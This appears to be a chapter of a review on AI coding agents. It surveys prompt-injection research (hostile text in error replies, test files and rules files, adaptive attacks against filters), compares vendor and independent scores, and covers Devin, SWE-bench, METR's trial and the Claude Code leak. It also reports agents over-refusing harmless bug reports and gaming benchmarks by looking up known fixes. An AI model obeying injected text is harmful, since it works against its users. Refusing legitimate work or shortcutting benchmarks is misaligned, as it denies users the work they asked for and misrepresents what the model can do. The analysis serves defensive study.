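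*Takedown* counts how many products an expert can break, so its result of five out of eight cannot be compared with AIShellJack's percentages. The result does show that approval prompts often failed to protect users at the time. All eight agents loaded rules files from the project, seven of them without telling the user. Lee and colleagues withheld the products' names, so readers cannot check whether their own agent was among the five or whether its vendor has fixed the weakness.

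### Where the hostile text arrives

Later experiments suggest that the same text can be nearly harmless in one place and very effective in another. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks through the messages that running software sends back to an agent. Suppose the online shop's code calls a delivery company's test server, which replies with an error that the agent has to read to do its job. Whoever controls the server can add instructions to that message, even without permission to access the developer's computer.

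Fu and colleagues gave two models identical malicious text in three positions.

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In a debugging file that was already there | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| In a log from the running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| In the reply to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A plausible explanation is that a reply to the agent's own action looks like the next step of the task, while text in an old file looks like background. If so, a test that only plants text in files will make a model look safer than it is.

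In a simple research harness, 2,845 of 3,000 attempts (94.8%) succeeded across five models and ten kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded less often in commercial products, but still worked 61.3% of the time in Codex and 58.7% in Claude Code. Both products resisted several of the blunter instructions until the researchers rephrased them. In these tests, the attacker must already control a service that the victim's agent uses, which is much harder than posting a bug report.

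The harness can matter as much as the model. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) placed malicious text in a project's test file and asked agents to run the tests. With the same model, GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of runs in Codex and 11.8% in OpenCode, another coding agent. With the newer GPT-5.5, it still succeeded in 45.0% of Codex runs. The rate for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was 12.5%. Each figure comes from about 40 runs, which is too few to separate OpenCode from Claude Code but enough to show that Codex did worse than either.

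The evidence is less clear on whether the user's phrasing makes a difference. Liu and colleagues tried five requests in Cursor, and 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeded with each. *Beyond the Payload* tested four ways of asking Codex to set up a project, and attacks succeeded between 17.5% and 37.5% of the time. That difference is roughly 7 successes against 15, and chance could explain much of it.

An attack can also succeed without any suspicious command. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes injected text that makes agents write code using an attacker's package instead of a well-known one. (The term "package hallucination" comes from models sometimes inventing package names by accident.) An approval prompt is little help, because the harmful part is one ordinary-looking line in the finished code.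 The researchers tested 8 harnesses and 13 models and report high success rates. They had refined the text on their own stand-in agent and it still worked on other harnesses and models, so an attacker doesn't need access to the victim's agent to prepare an attack on it.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Designers of a defence commonly test it on a public list of known attacks, which takes few resources and lets people compare results. But these attacks predate the defence, and designers can tune the defence to them, even unintentionally. Real attackers can also see that an attack has failed and write a new one.

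In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to hold attackers' success rates close to zero. Some were defences against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of a model, and the rest were against prompt injection. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed several texts, scored each by how the defended system reacted, and rewrote the most promising ones. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

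The table shows prompt-injection results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks such as handling messages and travel bookings. The last column gives the share of tasks that the agent completed, which indicates how much the defence interferes with its work.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
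| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filters text | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filters text | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0% | 71% | 39% |

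The third column shows that the fixed attack never succeeded against MELON or PIGuard, but it also never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defence. The adaptive attack succeeded against that undefended model in 75% of scenarios. A score of zero on a fixed list of attacks may therefore only mean that the list is out of date.

Training a model on known attacks did not solve the problem either. Against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injection, the fixed attack succeeded in 5% of scenarios and the adaptive attack in 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where training against a fixed set of manipulated pictures also failed to protect against new ones.

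People were better attackers than an automated search. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each scenario. The gap is partly due to the number of people trying, since the best single participant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

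The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had little to gain from making such defences look weak. But their results do not apply directly to coding agents, because the tasks were office work, the models are now old, and the program could try up to 800 texts against each scenario and see every response. A real attacker rarely sees how a stranger's agent responded, but can practise on a copy of the same product, and Wang and colleagues found that text prepared this way also works on the target.

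*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) later found the same pattern in jailbreaks of three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The models resisted most attacks and stopped almost all of those that used a fixed disguise. Most of the attacks that succeeded adapted over several attempts.

### Errors in a widely useful survey

Maloyan and Namiot's survey restates many of these results and is a convenient guide to the literature, but its numbers need checking against the original papers. For PIGuard, it gives an 89% success rate for adaptive attacks, but the highest rate Nasr and colleagues measured was 71%. It also credits Nasr and colleagues with results for TaskTracker and an instruction detector, neither of which was among the 12 defences they tested.

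Maloyan and Namiot's account of AIShellJack has similar problems. They write that attackers succeeded most often at stealing data (84%) and least often at gaining lasting access (41%). In Liu and colleagues' own results, stealing data had the lowest average success rate of all the goals, and lasting access reached 62.7%. Maloyan and Namiot seem to have taken the highest and lowest success rates from the overall range and assigned them to these two goals.

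The survey ran no experiments, so it has no results to compare with these. It counts 18 defences in its abstract but 12 in its list of contributions. It rates Claude Code's vulnerability as low, partly on the claim that the product has no option to skip approvals, but the Nx attackers had tried to use that option in August 2025.

### Vendors' scores and independent tests

Vendors publish their own attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat's summary of Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without additional safeguards. Attacks succeeded much more often when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had got through in 78.6% of cases without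 safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5, released in June, in coding tasks with 200 attempts at each scenario. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Anthropic probably made the test harder, since it would be odd if Opus had become easier to attack between versions 4.6 and 4.8. Anthropic also writes in the June card that Mythos 5, which it treats as equivalent to Fable 5 for these tests, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company.

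TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI attacked with another model trained for the purpose. Direct prompt injections succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77%. The indirect rate is the relevant one for coding agents, although it averages over attacks in emails, web pages and other material as well as code.

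Independent testers have reported much higher attack success rates for the finished products. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that, under ordinary indirect injection, Codex with GPT-5.4 followed the attacker in 23.3% of cases and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 in 16.7%. But Claude Code also completed only 36.7% of the users' tasks during the attacks, compared with 70.0% for Codex.

| Tester | Model or product | Task | Attempts | Success |
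|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, via VentureBeat | Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | 200, no safeguards | 0% |
| Anthropic, via Digital Applied | Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| OpenAI, via TechRepublic | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mixed, indirect attack | Average over attempts | 3.77% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Standard indirect attack | Fixed set of cases | 16.7% |
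| *Beyond the Payload* | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Running a project's tests | About 40 runs | 51.3% |
| Fu and colleagues | Claude Code | Debugging with a hostile service | Ten kinds of attack, some reworded | 58.7% |

The outside testers mostly used older or smaller models and chose situations in which an agent has good reason to trust what it reads, so this gap doesn't prove that the vendors misreported anything. But a developer can't assume that a 0% result in a restricted environment will hold in everyday work, which includes running strangers' tests and reading error messages.

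The latest independent evidence is more encouraging. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined hidden instructions that people had actually placed on GitHub and tested them on recent models. The stronger models resisted, either by refusing or by pointing out the injection. Sonnet 5.5 completed the user's task and named the injection in 24 of 43 runs. However, nobody had adapted these texts to the newest models, so the warning about fixed attacks applies here too. According to the study, anyone who sets up an agent to handle each new issue will tend to pick a small, fast model, and this setup is the most exposed to such attacks.

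### What the main defences cost

Instruction hierarchy training teaches a model to prioritise instructions by the role they come from, with tool output ranked lowest. Only the vendor can do this training, and users benefit without doing anything. But Codex and Claude Code both give the project's rules file the same rank as the user's messages, so the hierarchy provides no basis for rejecting a malicious rules file.

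Training a model to be cautious can also make it refuse legitimate work. An agent that refuses to read a bug report avoids any injection in it but leaves the bug unfixed. In the GitHub study, Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in 16. Six of the Opus refusals and four of the Sonnet refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text, so the visible, harmless content had probably triggered them.

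Filters are easier to add because they don't require changing the model. A second, usually small, model reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters they tested made the agent substantially less useful, but their own figures vary by filter. Protect AI and PIGuard roughly halved the share of tasks completed, while PromptGuard barely reduced it and stopped almost no attacks. For rules files, Wang and colleagues found that detectors either missed most attacks or raised many false alarms. This is to be expected, because even a legitimate rules file consists of instructions.

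Removing the places where attackers can hide instructions is more reliable. Harnesses can delete invisible comments from web text before the model reads it. The GitHub study found that this eliminated the threat it examined. However, honest projects lose the hidden instructions they had placed there for agents, and attackers can still put instructions in visible text.

An operator who can't retrain the model can put a security policy in the system prompt. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, generated such policies from records of known attacks. With one general policy, agents carried out 43.6% of harmful actions, down from 67.4% and about the same as with a separate filter, Llama Guard 3. A policy written for a single known type of attack brought the share down to 14.5%, but operators rarely know in advance which type to expect. The agents refused only 0.14% of harmless task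 descriptions.

That low refusal rate is attractive, but Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents finished those tasks. They also did not examine prompt injection separately or use attacks that adapted to the policy. Fu and colleagues found that general warnings in the prompt hardly helped, while explicit prohibitions stopped attacks but also made agents refuse many legitimate actions. The two groups' results may differ because they chose different kinds of harmless task.

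CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, is meant to limit what an attacker can do by fooling the model. One model sees the user's request but no outside text, and plans which tools to call and in what order. A second model extracts information from the outside text but can't call tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against rules before a sensitive action. A hostile email could still supply a false date but could not add a step to the plan.

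Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They call such designs "not a panacea" because the designs suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. According to Maloyan and Namiot, CaMeL can complete 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security.

Debugging is probably harder to fit into this scheme than office work. When a developer types "fix the failing tests", the right next step depends on the error output, so no model can plan the repair before something has read it. Letting the planner revise its plan after each result allows outside text to influence it again, but without revisions the agent can handle only repairs that could be planned without seeing the output.

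Least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires, limits what successful attacks can do. Maloyan and Namiot cite Meta's version, the "Rule of Two", which says an agent should have at most two of three things: contact with untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the power to change things or communicate with the outside. Coding agents normally have all three, so following the rule means giving up at least one. A developer might let the agent read strangers' bug reports only on a machine that holds no keys, or cut off its internet access while it works on private code.

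Limiting an agent's access takes effort, and some tasks will fail as a result. But unlike a filter, the limits don't depend on recognising an attack. If an agent's token doesn't cover a repository, rewording a bug report won't let the agent read that repository. The limits can still fail because of ordinary bugs in the harness, which model training would not fix.

### A small success rate over many attempts

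Even a 1% success rate per attempt can give an attacker who tries repeatedly a high chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 attempts at 1% each, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1% each, it is about 10%. If Anthropic's 0.41% for Fable 5 is the rate for a single attempt, the same formula gives 56% over 200 attempts.

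Real attempts are not independent, so these results are only a rough guide. An average success rate of 1% may hide large differences between tasks. In an extreme case, the attack always works on one task in 100 and never on the other 99. Someone who picks one of these tasks at random and repeats the attack 100 times still has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding, because every attempt on the same task has the same result.

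Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface show a milder version of this effect. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would almost certainly have included a success. The measured chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, which about eight independent attempts would have reached. In some scenarios, the attack evidently kept failing however often it was repeated.

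Attackers who learn from their failures get better with later attempts. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, only 1.1% of the texts submitted against GPT-5 with the MELON defence succeeded at one reasoning setting, but the participants eventually beat every challenge.

Outcomes for different developers are also linked. If thousands of people use the same version of an agent and it reads the same poisoned issue, the attack may succeed against a large share of them at once or against hardly any. A vendor's update can then protect them all on the same day. Most files and bug reports contain no attack, so 100 coding tasks don't amount to 100 attempted attacks. A developer's actual risk depends on how often the agent reads hostile text, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

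## 2024 to 2025: claims about coding ability and the first independent tests

Developers accept the risks of coding agents because they expect useful work in return. In 2024 and 2025, vendors made big promises about that work, and outsiders began to check them. The models involved are now several generations old, and current agents are far more capable. The early tests still matter because they exposed three gaps: between demonstrations and ordinary use, between benchmark scores and usable work, and between developers' sense of their speed and their actual speed.

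### Devin in the demonstration and in daily use

On March 12, 2024, the start-up Cognition announced Devin, the agent that Rehberger later tested for prompt injection. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Scott Wu (2024) called it "a tireless, skilled teammate" that could learn unfamiliar technologies, build and deploy whole apps, fix bugs and train other AI models. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* quotes further claims from the launch that Devin had passed practical interviews at leading AI companies and completed real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Most readers could not check these claims because Cognition had a waiting list for Devin.

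In April, the software developer Carl Brown criticized Cognition's Upwork video of Devin on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. He objected that Devin had not done the job the client advertised and had generated errors in its own code, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. 80 Level covered the dispute under the headline *First AI software engineer creators are accused of lying*. Whether anyone lied depends on what Cognition's staff believed. In its launch post, however, Cognition announced that Devin could do real Upwork jobs, while in the caption to the example it claimed only that Devin ran a computer vision model and compiled a report.

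Devin went on general sale in December 2024, and the first detailed accounts from paying users soon followed. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe 20 tasks that their team at the research lab Answer.AI gave Devin over a month. They list every task with its outcome, and the list agrees with their totals.

| Kind of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
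|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Devin did very well on its first task, copying data from a Notion database into Google Sheets in about an hour. This took only a few minutes of a person's time, and Devin guided the user through the menus needed to set up access. It failed at later tasks that looked similar, and the team never found a pattern they could use to predict which tasks would work.

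Some of Devin's failures were obvious, such as code so convoluted that the user gave up on it. Others took longer to notice, such as a website colour theme that appeared to work until someone tried to change it and found that all the colours came from the default theme. Devin also spent more than a day trying to deploy several apps in a way that the hosting service does not support, and invented features while doing so. One team member spent several hours on a feature with Devin, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

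Husain and colleagues graded their own tasks without fixed criteria, and sometimes generously. They counted one research task as a success although the code was not entirely correct. Their projects may also have been unusually hard for Devin. Three of the five failed changes to existing projects involved nbdev, a tool central to Answer.AI's work but used by few other companies.

Devin did no better in another small trial, which the blogger tuliren (2024) described in *Testing Devin*. Given ten tasks on a chat application at the company Liquid AI, it completed one fully and one partially, for $212. Four months later, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, tuliren (2025) was much happier, compared Devin to three to five interns per engineer, and was paying $500 a month for it privately. But tuliren also complained that such tools still failed as soon as a task became slightly more complex.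 Evidently, an agent that fails often can be worth its price to someone who picks small tasks and discards bad results quickly.

### What a SWE-bench score measures

At launch, Cognition also reported that Devin scored 13.86% on a benchmark called SWE-bench. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explains how the benchmark works.

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 issues from popular open-source Python projects, each paired with the pull request that resolved it. That pull request must include at least one test that failed before the change and passed afterwards. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, but not the tests, and can edit any of the code. The evaluator then runs the pull request's tests and counts the issue as resolved only if they all pass. If the online shop's project were included, the issue might read "some totals are a penny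 off", and the hidden tests would check a few prices.

Cognition ran Devin on a random quarter of the collection, with 45 minutes per issue and no human help. Devin resolved 79 of 570 issues (13.9%). The previous best system had resolved 1.96%, or 4.80% when the evaluators told the model which files to edit. The earlier systems were language models that could not freely explore the project and rerun the tests, as an agent can, so the comparison combines the effects of a better model and a better harness. Cognition acknowledged that the conditions were not strictly comparable.

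Vendors liked SWE-bench, which had clear advantages for them. It uses real bugs from real projects, whereas earlier benchmarks such as HumanEval only required one standalone function at a time. Its tests give the same result every time, so nobody has to judge the code by hand. The score is a single percentage, which is easy to put in an announcement.

Devin's percentage was a fair warning, since it meant that the agent failed on about six issues in seven. Answer.AI found almost the same rate, with 3 successes in 20 tasks, though the agreement may be a coincidence because the tasks were quite different and 20 is a small number. People came to expect Devin to perform like an engineer mainly because of the demonstrations, not the score.

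A score can still mislead. The tests sometimes require more than the issue specifies. One required an error message whose exact wording no one could have guessed from the issue. Devin resolved 23 of 100 sampled issues when Cognition showed it the tests in advance. The scoring also gives no partial credit. In one case, Devin made the right change to several data files but missed two others, and scored nothing.

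The models may also have memorized the fixes, because they train on public code and these are well-known public projects. Cognition admits this but points out that the competing models had the same advantage. It also removed all later versions of each project so that Devin could not look up the real fix.

The most serious limitation for users is that code can pass every test and still not be fit to merge into a project. The tests check how the code behaves, but not whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions, comes with documentation, or is secure, unless a test happens to cover it. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had preliminary evidence of this from several large projects. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often implement the core of what an issue asked for, but they typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the style rules,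 so a maintainer would have had to finish the work.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

The same researchers ran the best-known experiment of the period. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on projects they already knew. The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

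Each developer listed real tasks of up to about two hours, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed pull requests, but AI can raise both without developers getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. Defining the tasks before the coin flip largely avoids that problem.

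The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

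Becker and colleagues calculated the 19% from this equation:

log *T* = *α* + *β*·*A* + *δ*·log *F* + *ε*

*T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, *F* is the developer's forecast for the task without AI, and *ε* is random variation. The percentage change in time is e^*β* − 1. The equation includes the forecast as a measure of difficulty because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. Without that correction, the slowdown would be 34%.

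The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). One of the alternative methods Becker and colleagues tried gives a somewhat wider interval, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is not overwhelming. The evidence that they misjudged its effect is much stronger, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% speedup they believed they had achieved.

### Why it was slower and felt faster

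Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using screen recordings, surveys and interviews. They found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their code extremely well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. When allowed to use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. The researchers warn that the trial was too small to establish any single cause.

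The account of one participant, Domenic Denicola, helps explain the mistaken impression. Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a browser engine written in JavaScript, did nine tasks with AI and ten without. The agent repeatedly failed to follow the project's conventions, even with many examples in neighbouring folders, and got stuck on simple jobs such as sorting file names. But getting it to do all the work became a kind of game for Denicola, who found this more fun than typing for repetitive tasks, though he doubts that it was faster. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so many of them seem to have valued it for something other than speed.

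METR cautioned that its trial provides little evidence about most software developers, who may work on smaller or less familiar code, and none about other professions. It also did not rule out that developers would have benefited from using the same tools better, or would benefit from later models. METR's follow-up suggests that later models did help, although the size of the gain is unclear because many developers now refuse to work without AI.

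Critics mostly focused on the developers' inexperience with Cursor, which only 44% had used before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* quotes Willison's view that the study mainly demonstrated a steep learning curve. The article also highlights the one participant then known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was much faster with AI. A second developer, who had been slower with AI, later told METR about using Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. Counting both, the estimated gain for experienced users falls from roughly 25% to roughly zero.

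*On METR's AI Coding RCT*, a commentary on the trial, considers inexperience by far the strongest counterargument, but notes that if the tool were hard to learn, the developers should have improved during their first 30 to 50 hours, and they did not. Denicola, who was new to agents, also found this one easy to learn. Two people are too few to establish what an expert would achieve, but the data give the objection little support.

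The trial also mostly measured participants working with one agent on one task. Denicola thinks it is better to run many agents in parallel and review their work in turn, so that it no longer matters if one gets stuck, but few tools supported this in March 2025.

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job?*, complains about the elaborate statistics in METR's study and would have preferred a plain table of times. He considers the analysis no better or worse than other quantitative social science. He still concludes that expert developers are poor at predicting how long tasks will take and that people expect far too much of the new tools. This part of METR's result depends least on the choice of statistical method.

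### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

METR timed individual tasks but could not observe how AI affects a project over several months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, examined these longer-term effects in public repositories. It identified 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, dating adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor rules file or settings folder. Most had adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The study matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had not adopted Cursor. For each measure, it compared the change after adoption with the change in the matched projects over the same months (difference-in-differences).

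| Measure | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6% | No |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings from code-checking software | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

The increase in output was brief. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and after that neither measure of output was significantly higher than it would have been without Cursor. The additional warnings and complexity remained. (In their discussion, He and colleagues put the rise in complexity at 25%, which conflicts with their own results table.)

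Bigger projects produce more warnings, which explains much of that increase. Once the researchers accounted for code size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. Complexity, which measures how hard code is to follow, was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. So Cursor's code does not seem to have contained more detectable faults per line, but it would have been harder to maintain.

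He and colleagues also found that projects with more complex code and more warnings grew more slowly afterwards. They doubt that this alone cancelled out the early gain, and suspect that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and stopped. They cannot confirm this, because a rules file shows that somebody set up the tool but not whether anyone still uses it. The comparison projects may also have used other AI tools. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, which makes them very different from the projects METR studied, and companies with compulsory code review might catch more problems.

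### Working code and secure code

Ordinary test suites usually miss security flaws. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called SusVibes to measure security. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the result with little review.) The benchmark's 186 tasks come from real Python projects in which a human developer wrote a feature with a security flaw that someone later fixed.

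For each task, the researchers went back to the version before the fix and had a model remove the whole feature. Another model wrote a request for the feature that described what it should do but did not mention the security risk. The agent under test then had to write the feature again. One set of tests checked whether the new feature worked, and a second set, taken from the later fix and reviewed by people, checked whether the old flaw had returned. Across the 12 combinations of harness and model, most of the working code was insecure. Four of those combinations follow.

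| Harness | Model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.2% | 11.8% |
| Claude Code | Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.4% | 5.9% |
| SWE-agent | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% |

In the first row, 79.3% of the working solutions had the flaw. One of them was a password check for Django, a popular framework for building websites. It accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones, so it passed the ordinary tests and would have seemed fine to a user who only tried logging in. But in some cases it answered faster than it should have, and an attacker could have used the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist.

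Extra security instructions helped SWE-agent only a little. With just a general reminder about security, 11.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure. That share rose to 15.1% when the researchers also told the agent exactly which type of flaw to avoid. It was 14.5% when the agent had to identify the likely risks itself, but the share of solutions that worked, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%, and some code that had been secure no longer worked.

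These percentages cover only tasks in which a human developer had already made a security mistake, not agents' code in general. The researchers kept a task only if the original human version failed the security tests, so the developers who first wrote the features would score zero on this benchmark. SusVibes shows that agents make the same security mistakes as people and that ordinary tests do not reveal them, but it does not show that people write safer code.

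Published figures for the same benchmark differ. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* gives 61% working and 10.5% secure for the best combination, whereas the version of the paper that Zhao and colleagues published in 2026 gives 57% and 11.8%. Endor, which sells software security products, reran the benchmark with newer agents in 2026. In its *Agent Security League*, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code in 84.4% of tasks, but code that was also secure in only 7.8%. Codex with GPT-5.4 had the best security result, at 17.3%. Endor writes that even this leaves roughly nine in ten solutions vulnerable, but that is an overstatement, because the remaining 82.7% includes code that did not work. Endor also found that agents with access to the web and the project's history often looked up the known fix instead of writing their own, the shortcut Cognition had tried to block in 2024.

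## March 2026: the leak of Claude Code's source code

At the start of 2026, most public knowledge of commercial coding agents came from testing or reverse-engineering the finished products. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code's harness, and thousands of developers could read how it checks commands, instructs the model and tracks its users. Much of the code was ordinary engineering, but three features led critics to accuse Anthropic of hiding things from its customers and from open-source projects.

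### A debugging file in a public package

Anthropic writes Claude Code in the programming language TypeScript. Before each release, a build tool compresses the code and removes comments and meaningful names, so computers can still run it easily but people struggle to read it. A source map is a file that links the compressed code back to the original, so that developers can trace an error to the line they wrote. A vendor that wants to keep its source code private has to leave this file out of the release.

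Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm with a 59.8 MB source map. The map pointed to an archive of the complete source code on Anthropic's own cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anyone could download about 1,900 files containing some 512,000 lines of code. Chaofan Shou, whom VentureBeat describes as an intern at Solayer Labs, announced the discovery on X at 4:23 a.m. New York time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* explains that the build tool creates source maps by default and that Anthropic had failed to exclude this one.

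Anthropic told Axios that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and that it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The leak did not include the model. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual step in the release process that his team should have automated better. In ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, he added that such mistakes are never one person's fault and that the team had already improved the automation.

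Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought someone had skipped the normal release safeguards. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic denied this. If the company is right, its safeguards had no check that would catch a 60-megabyte debugging file. Anthropic had good reason to add one, because an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

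Anthropic had failed to control what went into an official release, as Amazon had with Amazon Q in 2025. The consequences for customers were much milder because the extra file could not do anything on their computers.

### Copies, takedowns and malware

Anthropic withdrew the faulty version, but the code had already spread. *Inside Claude Code*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports more than 40,000 copies. Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice under US copyright law, and GitHub removed about 8,100 repositories. Some of these were legitimate copies of code Anthropic had published on purpose, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026). The company called this an accident too. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that it then reduced the notice to one repository and 96 copies.

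Meanwhile, developers had used AI to rewrite the leaked program. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports that rewritten versions appeared on GitHub within 48 hours and that Anthropic's notices did not cover them. No court has decided whether a rewrite is an independent work if the AI was given the original. Anthropic might also struggle to claim copyright in the original, because the law requires meaningful human authorship and Cherny has said that Claude Code writes 100% of the code.

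Within a day, criminals were using the leak to spread malware. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes GitHub repositories that were advertised as containing the leaked code but delivered malware that steals passwords and other data. Some appeared near the top of Google's results for "Claude Code download", where people who only wanted to install the product could also find them. Trend Micro, which sells security software, scanned 104 repositories created in the week after the leak and confirmed that two distributed malware. The campaign had begun in February, before the leak, and had imitated more than 25 brands.

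That morning, an unrelated attack put malicious versions of axios, a package that Claude Code uses, on npm for about three hours. VentureBeat and InfoQ warned that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm during those hours might have received one. Neither reported that this had happened to anyone.

VentureBeat also warned that attackers could now study Claude Code's defences and design malicious projects to get past them. This concern is reasonable, since Nasr and colleagues had shown that attacks work much better when they adapt to a particular defence. However, a commentator quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the compressed code and the prompts had always been in the package for anyone determined to read them. Lee and colleagues had reverse-engineered several agents a year earlier without a leak. The readable version probably saved time for both attackers and researchers who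 wanted to find and report flaws.

### How the harness works

Alex Kim, an independent developer who uses Claude Code daily, published an analysis on the day of the leak. He found that every shell command goes through 23 numbered security checks. In a separate analysis, Crosley also counted 23 and found that the file containing them is 2,592 lines long. Many of the checks look for ways to disguise a harmful command as harmless. At least one addresses a bypass found in a review through HackerOne, a service that connects companies with outside testers.

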